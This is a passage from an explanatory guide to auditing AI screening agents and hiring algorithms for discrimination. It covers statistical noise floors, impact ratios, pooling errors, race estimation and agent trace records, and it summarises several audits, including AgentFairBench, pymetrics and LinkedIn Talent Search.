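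The formula assumes independent pairs. If the company makes 1,950 pairs by putting new names on 20 profiles, results from the same profile will tend to be similar, and the audit will be less precise than it looks. Writing more profiles is better than adding names to the same ones.

Morla and colleagues paid about $2.20 for 1,080 single-call decisions by Haiku. An agent that makes a dozen tool calls for each applicant will cost much more to test, so the company may want to begin by comparing scores, which can reveal a shift too small to change a decision.

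### Why six groups look further apart than two runs

A group difference is meaningful only if it can be distinguished from the noise floor, which is the difference between repeated runs on an identical profile. This comparison is easy to get wrong with more than two groups, as Morla and colleagues found in their own early draft. They had given each profile six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two sexes, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The gap was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs under the same name, and they interpreted it as a substantial disparity.

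But six random numbers spread out further than two. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, while the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1. To work out the effect for scores, suppose that the name makes no difference and let F(x) be the chance that a score is at most x. The range of k scores covers the point x unless all of them are at or below x, which has probability F(x)^k, or all of them are above it, which has probability (1 − F(x))^k. Adding up over all values of x gives the expected range:

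E[R_k] = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected range is 1.128σ for two scores and 2.534σ for six. The ratio is about 2.25, so nearly all of the apparent disparity came from comparing six scores with two. If two runs on the same dispatcher differ by 4 points on average, six names should produce a spread of about 9 points even without bias.

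Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a weak candidate passes 10% of the time regardless of name, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but at least one of six runs will differ from the others 47% of the time. Testers can fix this by building the noise floor from as many repeated runs as there are groups, or by dividing the six-group spread by 2.25, though the division is only right when the noise is roughly normally distributed. Morla and colleagues found that 32 of 40 sets of results were above the uncorrected floor, but only 10 were above the corrected one.

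A wide spread also doesn't show that any particular group is losing, because a different group may come last each time. To test for a consistent order, the auditor shuffles the six group labels among each profile's six scores, recalculates the average for each group and notes the gap between the highest and lowest averages. After 10,000 shuffles, the auditor can see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. (Shuffling can't test the original spread, because moving the labels doesn't change a profile's highest or lowest score.)

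An audit with many tests needs one more correction. If an unbiased agent takes 34 tests, one or two will probably be significant at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, which makes even one false alarm unlikely but can miss real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 5% × its position / 34, and counts that result and all those before it as significant. Kline and colleagues used a similar method to identify 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and they expected at least 22 of them to have a real gap.

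### What AgentFairBench found

Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The final hiring set had 24 profiles, and the lending and medical triage sets had 12 each. In hiring, the models decided whether to advance a candidate and gave a score out of 100. In lending, they decided whether to approve a loan and chose an interest-rate tier. In triage, they decided whether to escalate a patient and assigned an urgency level.

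Four of the five conditions were meant to represent increasing agency. The prompt told the model to decide directly, to reason step by step first, to imagine an advocate and a sceptic debating the case, or to decide whether it wanted one more piece of information. The fifth condition, a control, added a neutral instruction about as long as the request for reasoning. The tests of Haiku and Llama covered all five conditions in all three fields. The reported results for Sonnet and Fable cover only hiring, with the direct instruction and the imagined debate.

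That produced 34 combinations of model, field and condition. After correction for multiple tests, four showed a consistent order among the groups. All four were in hiring: Sonnet in both its conditions, Fable with the debate and Llama with the direct instruction. White men's names got the lowest average score in each. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, and the standard deviation of the group effects was only 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise between calls.

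In two other combinations, both with Llama, the spread was reliably wider than the corrected noise floor, but no group consistently came last. (This leaves out several cases where Llama repeated itself so exactly that there was almost no noise to compare with.)

A small shift in scores can still change who advances near a cut-off. With the direct instruction, Sonnet advanced 50% of the profiles with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names. The impact ratio of 0.77 is below the four-fifths threshold, but the difference is only seven decisions, because each group had 48 (two for each of 24 profiles). No other combination fell below the threshold.

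The evidence that white men's names score lowest is weak. These names came last in both the original hiring profiles and the ones that Morla and colleagues added later, which would happen by chance 1 time in 36. But each group had only five names, too few to separate the effect of the group from that of the particular names. And when Haiku reasoned first, Black men's names came last instead. The gap between groups was then 4.5 points, the largest in the study, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

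The results for loans are weaker evidence. Haiku approved 94% of the borderline applications, which left little room for a name to matter. Llama approved 56%, and its approval rates still showed no consistent order across names. The underwriter who reviewed the profiles found them realistic but often lacking information. A large effect is therefore unlikely in these models, but a moderate one could have gone unnoticed.

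Asking for more deliberation did not steadily widen the gaps. However, every condition was a single call and no tool ran, so this result offers little reassurance to someone deploying a screening agent. When Haiku could ask for more information about job candidates, it did so for 8% to 17% of each group, and the differences between groups were well within chance. A company could likewise compare how many searches its agent makes for each group.

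Morla and colleagues recommend using 36 profiles and running each version three times to detect moderate effects. In their simulations, this design detected a shift of half a noise standard deviation in one group 97% of the time.

### An audit of fourteen models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used many more pairs and a simpler question. The researchers wrote four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level US jobs. The candidates in each pair were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. Each of 14 models saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. This gave 24,024 pairs per model, enough to detect gaps of well under one percentage point.

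| Model | Callback rate for white names minus rate for Black names |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | −0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | −0.14 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | −3.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | −0.16 (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one that favoured white names. It accepted only the candidate with the white name in 953 pairs, and only the candidate with the Black name in 443. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. Seven of the nine significant gaps remained so after a Bonferroni correction. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women by up to 5.8 points. The other two showed no significant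 gap.

Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across model generations and suggest that changes in safety training caused it. The newer models clearly don't share the old bias in this test. But one model is weak evidence about all the models built in 2023, and the audit did not test what caused the change. The paper also says that Kline and colleagues found a gap of 1.6 points among human employers, but Kline and colleagues reported 2.1. GPT-3.5 Turbo was therefore about as biased as those employers, not more biased.

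The two audits' results are fairly consistent. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3 points in this audit and gave white men's names the lowest scores in AgentFairBench. Haiku's gap of 0.7 points is far too small to detect with 24 profiles, which may be why AgentFairBench found no consistent order for it.

Bias in either direction is a problem for an employer. Title VII protects white applicants and men too, so an agent that prefers Black or female candidates because of their names exposes the employer to a disparate-treatment claim.

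### Cues beyond the name

Real résumés can reveal gender through wording as well as names. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions kept the same work history, education and skills but differed in name, honorific, pronouns, descriptive phrases, and a clause about memberships and languages. A woman might be described as an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and the matching man as a "technical" professional and a "technical lead".

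Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) estimated a salary for each version, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Each model did this in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. The models gave the male versions higher average salary estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences between races varied much more from model to model.

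Keita and colleagues then separated the name line from the descriptive phrases by swapping them between the male and female versions of 300 résumés. These are the effects on estimated salary when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter:

| Model | Man's name, honorific and pronouns | Male-coded phrases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
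| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

An audit that changed only the name line would have cleared GPT-4o mini, even though the male-coded phrases raised its estimates. When the models acted as senior experts, the name line had a significant effect only for Llama, but the phrases still raised all four models' estimates. Some of this effect may not be bias, because "technical lead" could describe real experience and "people manager" a different job. A language model also wrote the phrases, and nobody checked how strongly people associate them with men or women. The freight company can keep differences in experience or job out of its test by using phrases that differ in tone but describe the same duties.

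The suggested jobs show why a noise floor matters. GPT-4o mini's top five jobs for the male and female versions had an average overlap of only 0.37, where 1 means identical lists. This low overlap could come from random variation between answers rather than from steering men and women into different work. In a smaller test with eight résumés, two answers to the same prompt overlapped by 0.52 and answers for men and women by 0.53, so changing the gender made no more difference than repeating the prompt.

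### Why the findings point in different directions

One reason results differ is the kind of model tested. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two texts are. They selected the 10% of résumés most similar to each job advert. Résumés with White names were selected more often in 85.1% of the tests, and those with Black names in 8.6%. The newer chat models showed the opposite bias. An agent may use an embedding model to find candidates and a chat model to score them, so it could have both biases at different stages.

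Part of the preference for white names may be a preference for common names. Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text. They did this to reflect the US population, but it makes the effect of race harder to isolate.

The result of a matched-profile test also depends on which trait varies. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, gave five small models three candidates with the same name, gender, race and qualifications. One said they had a disability, one said they had none and one declined to answer. All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often. When the candidates differed in gender instead, the models mostly preferred women. An employer that tested only gender could conclude that these models help disadvantaged groups and miss the penalty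 for disability.

| Task | Cue | Who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to an interview, 2023 chat model | Name | White and male names |
| Yes or no to an interview, newer chat models | Name | Black and female names, or nobody |
| Score for a hiring profile | Name | Usually nobody; white men lowest where a consistent order appeared |
| Salary estimate | Name, pronouns and phrases | Men |
| Similarity to a job advert | Name | White and male names |
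| Choice among three candidates | Disability statement | The candidate without a disability |

The form of the question can change who benefits. A model could advance slightly more women and still estimate lower salaries for them. It may learn the first tendency from safety training and the second from text about existing pay gaps, but this explanation is a guess because nobody has run these tests on the same profiles. Forcing a choice between equal candidates also magnifies small preferences that might disappear if the model scored each candidate separately.

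Prompt wording also affects the results. When Keita and colleagues told the models to estimate a salary "based on the name only" but still gave them the whole résumé, the gender gap widened in eight of ten cases. Telling the models to act as a fairness-trained expert narrowed the gap in some cases and widened it in others. The researchers also cite an experiment in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of a prompt, and another in which simple anti-bias prompts stopped working once the prompt included realistic context.

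Published audits are therefore a poor substitute for testing the actual agent. The freight company needs to run the test with its own model version, instructions, tools and cut-off, and repeat it when any of them changes.

### What a clean result leaves open

Names also suggest class and origin. Ten volunteers rated the names in AgentFairBench without seeing any profiles. They associated Black names with lower social status in 56% of ratings but never did so for white names. They also assumed that people with Hispanic names were foreign-born in 95% of ratings. An agent that treats matched profiles differently could therefore be responding to class or immigration rather than race.

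Class does not seem to have explained much of the difference in callbacks in the field experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between the typical education of mothers who chose a name and the callbacks it received. Language models may respond differently, which an auditor can check by including names that suggest the same race but different social backgrounds.

Invented applicants have no history on the web, so an agent that searches for one will find nothing or a stranger with the same name. If the agent deducts points when it can't find a public profile, both versions of the invented dispatcher lose the same number, and the audit finds no bias, even if real members of group B have fewer public profiles and lose more points on average. Giving the agent stored search results keeps the test controlled, but the test then shows only how the agent uses those results,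 not what a live search would return for different people.

The company can still examine the agent's search queries, since the agent writes them before it sees any results. It can count how often the agent adds words such as "court" or "complaint" to queries for each set of names. A difference would be a warning sign even if the final scores matched.

The audit's biggest limitation is that it can't detect when a rule applied equally to everyone falls harder on one group. It can only reveal that the agent treats two otherwise identical people differently, because both profiles in a matched pair have the same work history, address and habits. Applicant 412 lost eight points for moving four times in five years. A copy of her file with a name typical of group A would lose the same eight points, so the audit would not flag the deduction. Among the 1,000 real applicants, however, group B got eight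 fewer interviews because of that deduction.

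## Measuring selection rates on real applicants

The unequal effect of a rule like the address deduction shows up only in which real applicants pass. The usual measure is each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who pass a stage. The result depends on which stages and jobs the company counts together, and on whether it knows each applicant's group.

### The ratio and the significance test

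Suppose the agent shortlists 140 of the 700 dispatcher applicants in group A and 36 of the 300 in group B. The selection rates are 20% and 12%, so the impact ratio is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

A low ratio can also be bad luck. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, count a disparity as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. Their test divides the difference between the two rates by its standard error:

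z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here s is a group's selection rate, n is its number of applicants and p is the selection rate for all applicants combined. For the dispatchers, p is 0.176, the standard error is 0.026 and z is about 3.0, above the usual threshold of 1.96. If both groups had the same chance of selection, a gap this large would occur about once in 400 rounds of hiring.

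The ratio measures how big the gap is, while z measures how hard it is to explain by chance. They often disagree:

| Selected from A | Selected from B | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 of 700 | 36 of 300 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 10 of 50 | 3 of 25 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| 14,000 of 70,000 | 5,700 of 30,000 | 0.95 | 3.6 |
| 665 of 700 | 240 of 300 | 0.84 | 7.4 |

In the second row, two more people from group B would have closed the gap, so the ratio of 0.60 means little. The gap in the third row is almost certainly real but small. The last row is the most worrying because the stage passes the four-fifths rule yet rejects 20% of group B and only 5% of group A. When nearly everyone passes, the ratio changes little even if rejection rates differ a lot, so the company should compare rejection rates too.

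A very small group can also distort the benchmark. The rule compares each group's selection rate with the highest rate of any group, so if three of the five applicants from a third group get through, every other group may be compared with a rate of 60%.

A confidence interval for the ratio is more informative than a significant z, which rules out equal rates but doesn't establish that the true ratio is below 0.8. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/36 − 1/300 + 1/140 − 1/700), or 0.174, which gives a 95% interval for the ratio from 0.43 to 0.84. The company can be confident that group B is at a disadvantage and fairly confident that the disadvantage breaches the rule.

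The four-fifths rule comes from the 1978 selection guidelines. It has always been a rule of thumb for deciding what to investigate, and the calculation will be just as useful if the EEOC rescinds the guidelines.

### Four stages that pass and a process that fails

Suppose the agent filters the forms, checks work histories, scores a route-planning exercise and picks a shortlist. At each of these four stages, 80% of the remaining applicants from group A and 72% of those from group B get through, so every stage has a ratio of 0.9 and passes comfortably. But only 27% of group B get through all four stages, compared with 41% of group A, so the overall ratio is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

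A vendor that audits only its own stage can therefore truthfully report a good result while the employer's whole process fails. A stage can also fail while the whole process passes, and under *Connecticut v. Teal* a balanced final result does not excuse an unbalanced stage. The company needs the ratio for every stage and for the whole process. With an agent, that means recording in each trace where the person dropped out, even if the agent never scored them.

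### Two jobs that cancel each other out

Now suppose the company advertises two jobs, and the groups apply to them in different proportions.

| | Selected from A | Selected from B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day dispatcher | 50 of 100 (50%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Night dispatcher | 60 of 300 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 400 (27.5%) | 119 of 400 (29.8%) | 1.08 |

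Group B has a lower selection rate in each job but a higher one overall, because most of its members applied for the day job, which is easier to get. Pooling the jobs can also create a gap that isn't present in any of them, much as Berkeley's overall admission rates made women look worse off than the rates for each department did.

The company can avoid this by comparing people within each job and adding up the results. If group B had passed at group A's rate in each job, the company would have selected 150 people from group B for the day job instead of 105, and 20 for the night job instead of 14. The total shortfall is 51 people.

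A property manager can likewise add up results across many lettings. Suppose 30% of the qualified applicants for each of 50 flats belong to group B. If group membership made no difference, about 15 of the successful tenants would come from B. If only 7 do, that is about 2.5 standard deviations below the expected number. A lender can compare approval rates in the usual way, but it should also compare the interest rates it gives the people it approves, because selection rates don't show whether one group gets worse offers.

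### Four million real applications

Bommasani and colleagues found the pooling error in the largest set of real decisions by hiring software that outsiders have examined. The data came from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games, and covered 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and those above 0.5 got a "recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications did not get one. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because a position attracted an average of 2,404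 applications, too many for anyone to read them all.

Across all positions combined, the software recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest ratio to the white rate is 0.90, for Black applicants, which is above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. The vendor had published similar results itself. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that she had expected the vendor's algorithms to be an example of best practice.

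Position by position, the results look different:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to them | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Recommendations missing, compared with the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

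The widely quoted figures of 26% and 15% are shares of applications. Stanford HAI and Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* both give them as shares of applicants, but the actual shares of applicants are higher.

Analyzing race and sex together revealed more adverse impact. Nearly 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, while only 1.8% of positions had adverse impact against women as a whole.

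Testing hundreds of positions separately makes false alarms likely, so Bommasani and colleagues excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants, instead of 10.6%. Grouping positions by occupation hid some of the adverse impact. In business and finance, for example, the average ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, but 14% of positions showed adverse impact.

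These disparities appeared even though game data includes no names, schools or hobbies, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics had checked seven models and found that the training did constrain them to avoid adverse impact. The applicants may have differed from the people on whom pymetrics tested its models, but the study didn't establish the cause. Whatever the cause, an employer should repeat a vendor's pre-launch test on its own applicants.

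About 60% of the study's applicants did not state their race. The researchers expect this to hide some adverse impact because it left too few people to test in many positions, but applicants who withheld their race may also differ from those who stated it. Many applicants lived outside the United States, so the American standard is a benchmark for their cases, not the law. The study had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted performance. The results are strong evidence that the disparities exist, but they don't show whether an employer could have justified them or found a fairer alternative.

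Press reports show no public response from the vendor, pymetrics. Its owner, Harver, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds 'clear racial disparities'*), and the radio programme Marketplace could not reach pymetrics, according to Northeastern University.

New York City's bias audits may repeat the pooling error. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's example calculation appears to merge data from different positions and even different employers.

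Selection rates also don't show whether the people an employer rejected would have done well. Bana advises regularly letting a random subset of applicants past the first screen to see how they fare, HR Dive reports. The freight company could, for example, interview 20 people chosen at random from below the cut-off. This would take a few days of a recruiter's time and provide evidence about rejected applicants that analyzing the shortlist can't.

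### Rejected everywhere

An applicant who fails one employer's screen may have less chance of passing the next if both employers use the same vendor. The vendor Pymetrics, for example, reused each person's game results for 330 days and used 42 of its models for more than one employer.

Among the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% were never recommended. If each decision had independently gone against 41.8% of people, only about 3% would never have been recommended. Among the 522 who applied to ten positions, 4% (about 20 people) were never recommended. The result for ten positions is more striking, but it is based on far fewer people.

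Some of these people may have been poor candidates, whom separate employers would also have rejected. Bommasani and colleagues respond to this with data from Kline and colleagues' experiment at 108 large companies, where rejections did look independent. The comparison is weaker than it seems because Kline and colleagues deliberately made their invented applicants about equally appealing, so there were few weak candidates for every employer to turn down.

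For a simulation, the researchers had pymetrics run 939 of the applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But when the simulated applicants kept to the kinds of jobs that people like them had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Screening agents could plausibly cause the same problem if many employers build them on the same language model, though this study did not test that. No single employer could detect the problem from its own selection rates.

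### Measuring a ranking

The dispatchers' ratio of 0.60 applies to a shortlist of 176. In the earlier case, where only the top 100 got interviews, group B had 18 of the interviews and the ratio was 0.51. The same ranking can produce both ratios, and a recruiter may stop reading at any point, so measuring the ratio at one cut-off is not enough.

A simple remedy is to compare a group's share of the top k applicants with its share of all applicants, for several values of k. Group B makes up 30% of all applicants but 18% of the top 100 and 20% of the top 176.

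Order within the top k can matter too. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a measure called exposure, which gives each person a weight that falls with rank, because recruiters pay most attention to the top. One common weight is 1 / log₂(rank + 1), so first place counts 1, third place 0.5 and seventh place 0.33. Suppose three of the top ten people are from B and the other seven are from A. B's share of the top ten is 30% in any order, but B's average exposure is 58% of A's if its members are in 8th, 9th and 10th place, and 97% if they are in 2nd, 5th and 8th.

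However, the weights are assumptions about how people read. If the recruiter opens all ten profiles, the order is harmless. The freight company can replace the assumed weights with ones based on its own records of which profiles the recruiter opened.

A ranking can also be accurate overall and still push one group down, so a good score on a standard measure of search quality does not rule this out.

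### The LinkedIn audit

LinkedIn Talent Search, which recruiters use to find candidates, is the best-documented example. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), LinkedIn reported that nearly three times as many searches had representative results after it started re-ranking results by gender. The method keeps each gender's share of the first k places as close as possible to its share of all the candidates found. If 30% of the candidates found are women, seven or eight of the first 25 should be women.

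Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, checked this without LinkedIn's permission or knowledge. They paid for a basic recruiter account, ran 78 searches from New York and collected about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender from first names, and in a sample of 5,700, these inferences matched their own reading of names and photographs 95% of the time.

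Their main measure, which LinkedIn had introduced, is called skew:

skew = ln(group's share of the top k / group's share of all candidates found)

It is zero when the shares match and negative when the group is under-represented. For group B in the top 100 dispatchers, it is ln(0.18 / 0.30) = −0.51. MinSkew is the skew of whichever group is worst off. LinkedIn had reported an average MinSkew of −0.011 for the top 100, which means that the worse-off gender had about 99% of its proper share. Behzad and colleagues found much lower values across 72 searches:

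| Places counted | Average MinSkew | Worse-off gender's presence, relative to its share |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | 70% |
| 50 | −0.278 | 76% |
| 75 | −0.247 | 78% |
| 100 | −0.213 | 81% |

Part of this comes from how MinSkew is defined. With two genders, one is always at or below its share, so MinSkew can never be positive, and random variation alone lowers its average. If 30% of a large pool are women, even a random order gives an average MinSkew of about −0.2 for the first 25 places. The figures are therefore good evidence that the results were less balanced than LinkedIn had reported, but weaker evidence that the ranking disadvantaged anyone.

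The direction of the gap is more informative, because women consistently fared worse in the 12 searches with nearly complete data. In nearly all the job-specific searches, they were under-represented in the first 25 places. The gap mostly disappeared after the third or fourth page. When the researchers repeated searches on later days, women were also about 7 percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of the top 25 or top 50.

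The account showed only people within three connections of its owner, so another recruiter might see different results. The audit did not measure qualifications, and LinkedIn's ranking also reflects how likely someone is to reply to a recruiter.

LinkedIn may no longer be aiming for proportional results everywhere. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (2023) applies a different standard, predictive parity, to a feature that recommends similar profiles. This standard requires that a given score mean the same chance of success for men and women. A ranking can meet it and still have few women at the top, if fewer women score highly. An auditor has to choose between proportional results and predictive parity before looking at the results, because a company could otherwise pick whichever standard it passes.

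When an agent finds candidates through such a search, any imbalance in the results is in its pool before it scores anyone. If it reads only the first page of 25, its pool comes from the part of the list where the imbalance was greatest.

### Language models against a vendor's own model

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) reports impact ratios for general language models on real applicants. All four authors work for Eightfold, the company in the *Kistler* lawsuit, and compared the language models with Eightfold's own product, Match Score. They used about 10,000 candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024, with names and other personal details removed. Each model scored every pair, and a score at or above that model's median counted as a pass.

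| Model | Accuracy (AUC) | Lowest ratio by gender | Lowest ratio by race | Lowest ratio by race and gender together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Successful candidates are those who got an on-site interview, an offer or a job.

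The comparison probably favors Match Score. The data came from Eightfold's own bias audit, so recruiters may have seen its score before deciding whom to interview. If they did, Match Score was partly predicting its own effect on their decisions. It was also the only model trained on hiring data, and the language models were given no examples.

The race ratios also need care because they pool many industries and roles, the same error that the pymetrics data exposed. A low ratio might therefore partly reflect who applied for which job. The lowest of seven groups will also look worse than average by chance alone, just as results for six names spread further apart than results for two runs. GPT-4o's lowest ratio was for Native Americans, and its margin of error of 0.07 extends above 0.8. Its ratio for Black candidates was 0.86. Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that noise cannot explain the disparities.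 That is too strong for GPT-4o's lowest ratio, but more convincing for the models with ratios below 0.7.

All the models are now at least a year old, so the ranking of products is little use to a buyer today, but two findings still matter. Removing names left large differences between racial groups in the language models' scores, a result that matched profiles could not have revealed. GPT-4o's almost perfect balance between men and women also did not predict its results by race.

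### When nobody recorded the groups

All these calculations require knowing who belongs to which group. Asking people is best, but many don't answer. Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race in its survey, according to Behzad and colleagues. US lenders generally aren't allowed to ask applicants for small personal loans about their race. When auditors lack this data, they estimate race from surnames and addresses, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

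The method estimates an applicant's group from her surname and where she lives. Suppose 40% of people with her surname belong to group B and 60% to group A, and her district is home to 6% of all members of B but only 1% of all members of A. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives a weight of 0.40 × 0.06 = 0.024 for B and 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006 for A, so the chance that she belongs to B is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.006), or 80%. This assumes that, within each group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

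Estimates of race can be poor. Behzad and colleagues had no addresses and used only full names to sort people into four racial groups. The software's labels matched those of human annotators 65.5% of the time, rising to 72% when the groups were reduced to "white" and "other". The annotators, who also saw photographs, agreed with each other on 82% of people with four groups and 88% with two. Meta has reported a maximum accuracy of 85% for BISG itself.

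Random mistakes make a disparity look smaller, because each estimated group contains some members of the other. In the dispatcher case, where the true rates are 20% and 12%, they would have this effect:

| People in each group with the wrong label | Rate for "A" | Rate for "B" | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 12.0% | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 5% | 19.8% | 12.9% | 0.65 | 2.7 |
| 15% | 19.4% | 14.3% | 0.74 | 2.0 |
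| 28% | 18.9% | 15.8% | 0.84 | 1.2 |

With labels as unreliable as the two-group labels in the LinkedIn audit, a serious disparity passes both tests. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them. If 15% of labels are wrong, the people labelled "B" are about 71% B and 29% A, and those labelled "A" are 93% A and 7% B. Each labelled group's selection rate is then a weighted average of the true rates for A and B, which gives two equations the auditor can solve to estimate the true rates. The corrected figures are less precise, though, and the method fails if the labelling errors are related to who gets selected.

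Audits for proxies often infer applicants' race from the same data the agent used, which can distort the measured selection rates. Suppose 640 applicants from racial group A and 160 from group B live in the west of a city, and 60 from A and 140 from B live in the east. The agent shortlists 20% of each group in the west and 10% of each group in the east. The true selection rates are 19.1% for A and 15.3% for B, a ratio of 0.80. An auditor who uses postcodes to label everyone in the west "A" and everyone in the east "B" will get a ratio of 0.50, because those labels compare the two areas rather than the two racial groups.

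BISG also uses surnames, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The company can check how much remains by asking a random sample of applicants to state their group on the separate form that the agent never sees, then comparing the ratio for stated groups with the ratio for estimated groups among the same people. LinkedIn keeps its own estimates as probabilities, combines them into totals and then discards them, which protects people's privacy better than storing a label for each person. None of this helps with disability, because surnames and addresses don't reveal it.

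## Finding the step that introduced the disparity

A gap in selection rates shows that group B is at a disadvantage, but not which step caused it. The agent may have written different queries for group B, found different pages or judged the same facts differently, and each problem needs a different fix. To find the step responsible, the company must rerun the agent with one thing changed, which is possible only if it kept a good enough trace of the original run.

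### What the trace has to contain

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, list the usual contents of an agent's trace, including its instructions, queries, retrieved documents, tool results, memory and messages. A screening agent's trace also needs the fields and scores that came between the evidence and the decision:

| What to keep | What it shows for applicant 412 |
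|---|---|
| Exact queries | The agent added "court" and "complaint" |
| Pages and tool results as the agent received them | Which page brought in her name and photograph |
| Extracted fields, with the source text | Six years at a taxi firm, four moves in five years |
| Memory, messages and summaries | Where four moves became "some instability" |
| Scoring code and every intermediate score | The eight points she lost for moving |
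| Versions of the model, prompts, settings and tools | Which agent to rerun |

An investigator needs a saved copy of a page, not just a link, because the page may have changed since the agent read it. Prompts, search indexes and tool definitions can change too. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, recommend recording who changed each one and when. In their hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to work out which model version and prompt were in use at the time. They say this information is often scattered across companies' logs, configuration files and emails.

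The company also needs traces for the applicants it rejected. The address deduction pushes people out of the top 100, so few of the applicants who stay in it will have lost many points to the deduction. Someone who read only the traces of those who remain could conclude that the deduction hardly matters.

The trace should also record evidence, assessments, exceptions and decisions separately, as *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) recommends. If a recruiter waives the route-planning exercise for someone and the record says only "requirement met", nobody can later check whether most waivers went to group A. Keeping the source text matters because models misread résumés. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from each résumé, MiniMax-M3 detected 26% of the gaps and DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87%.

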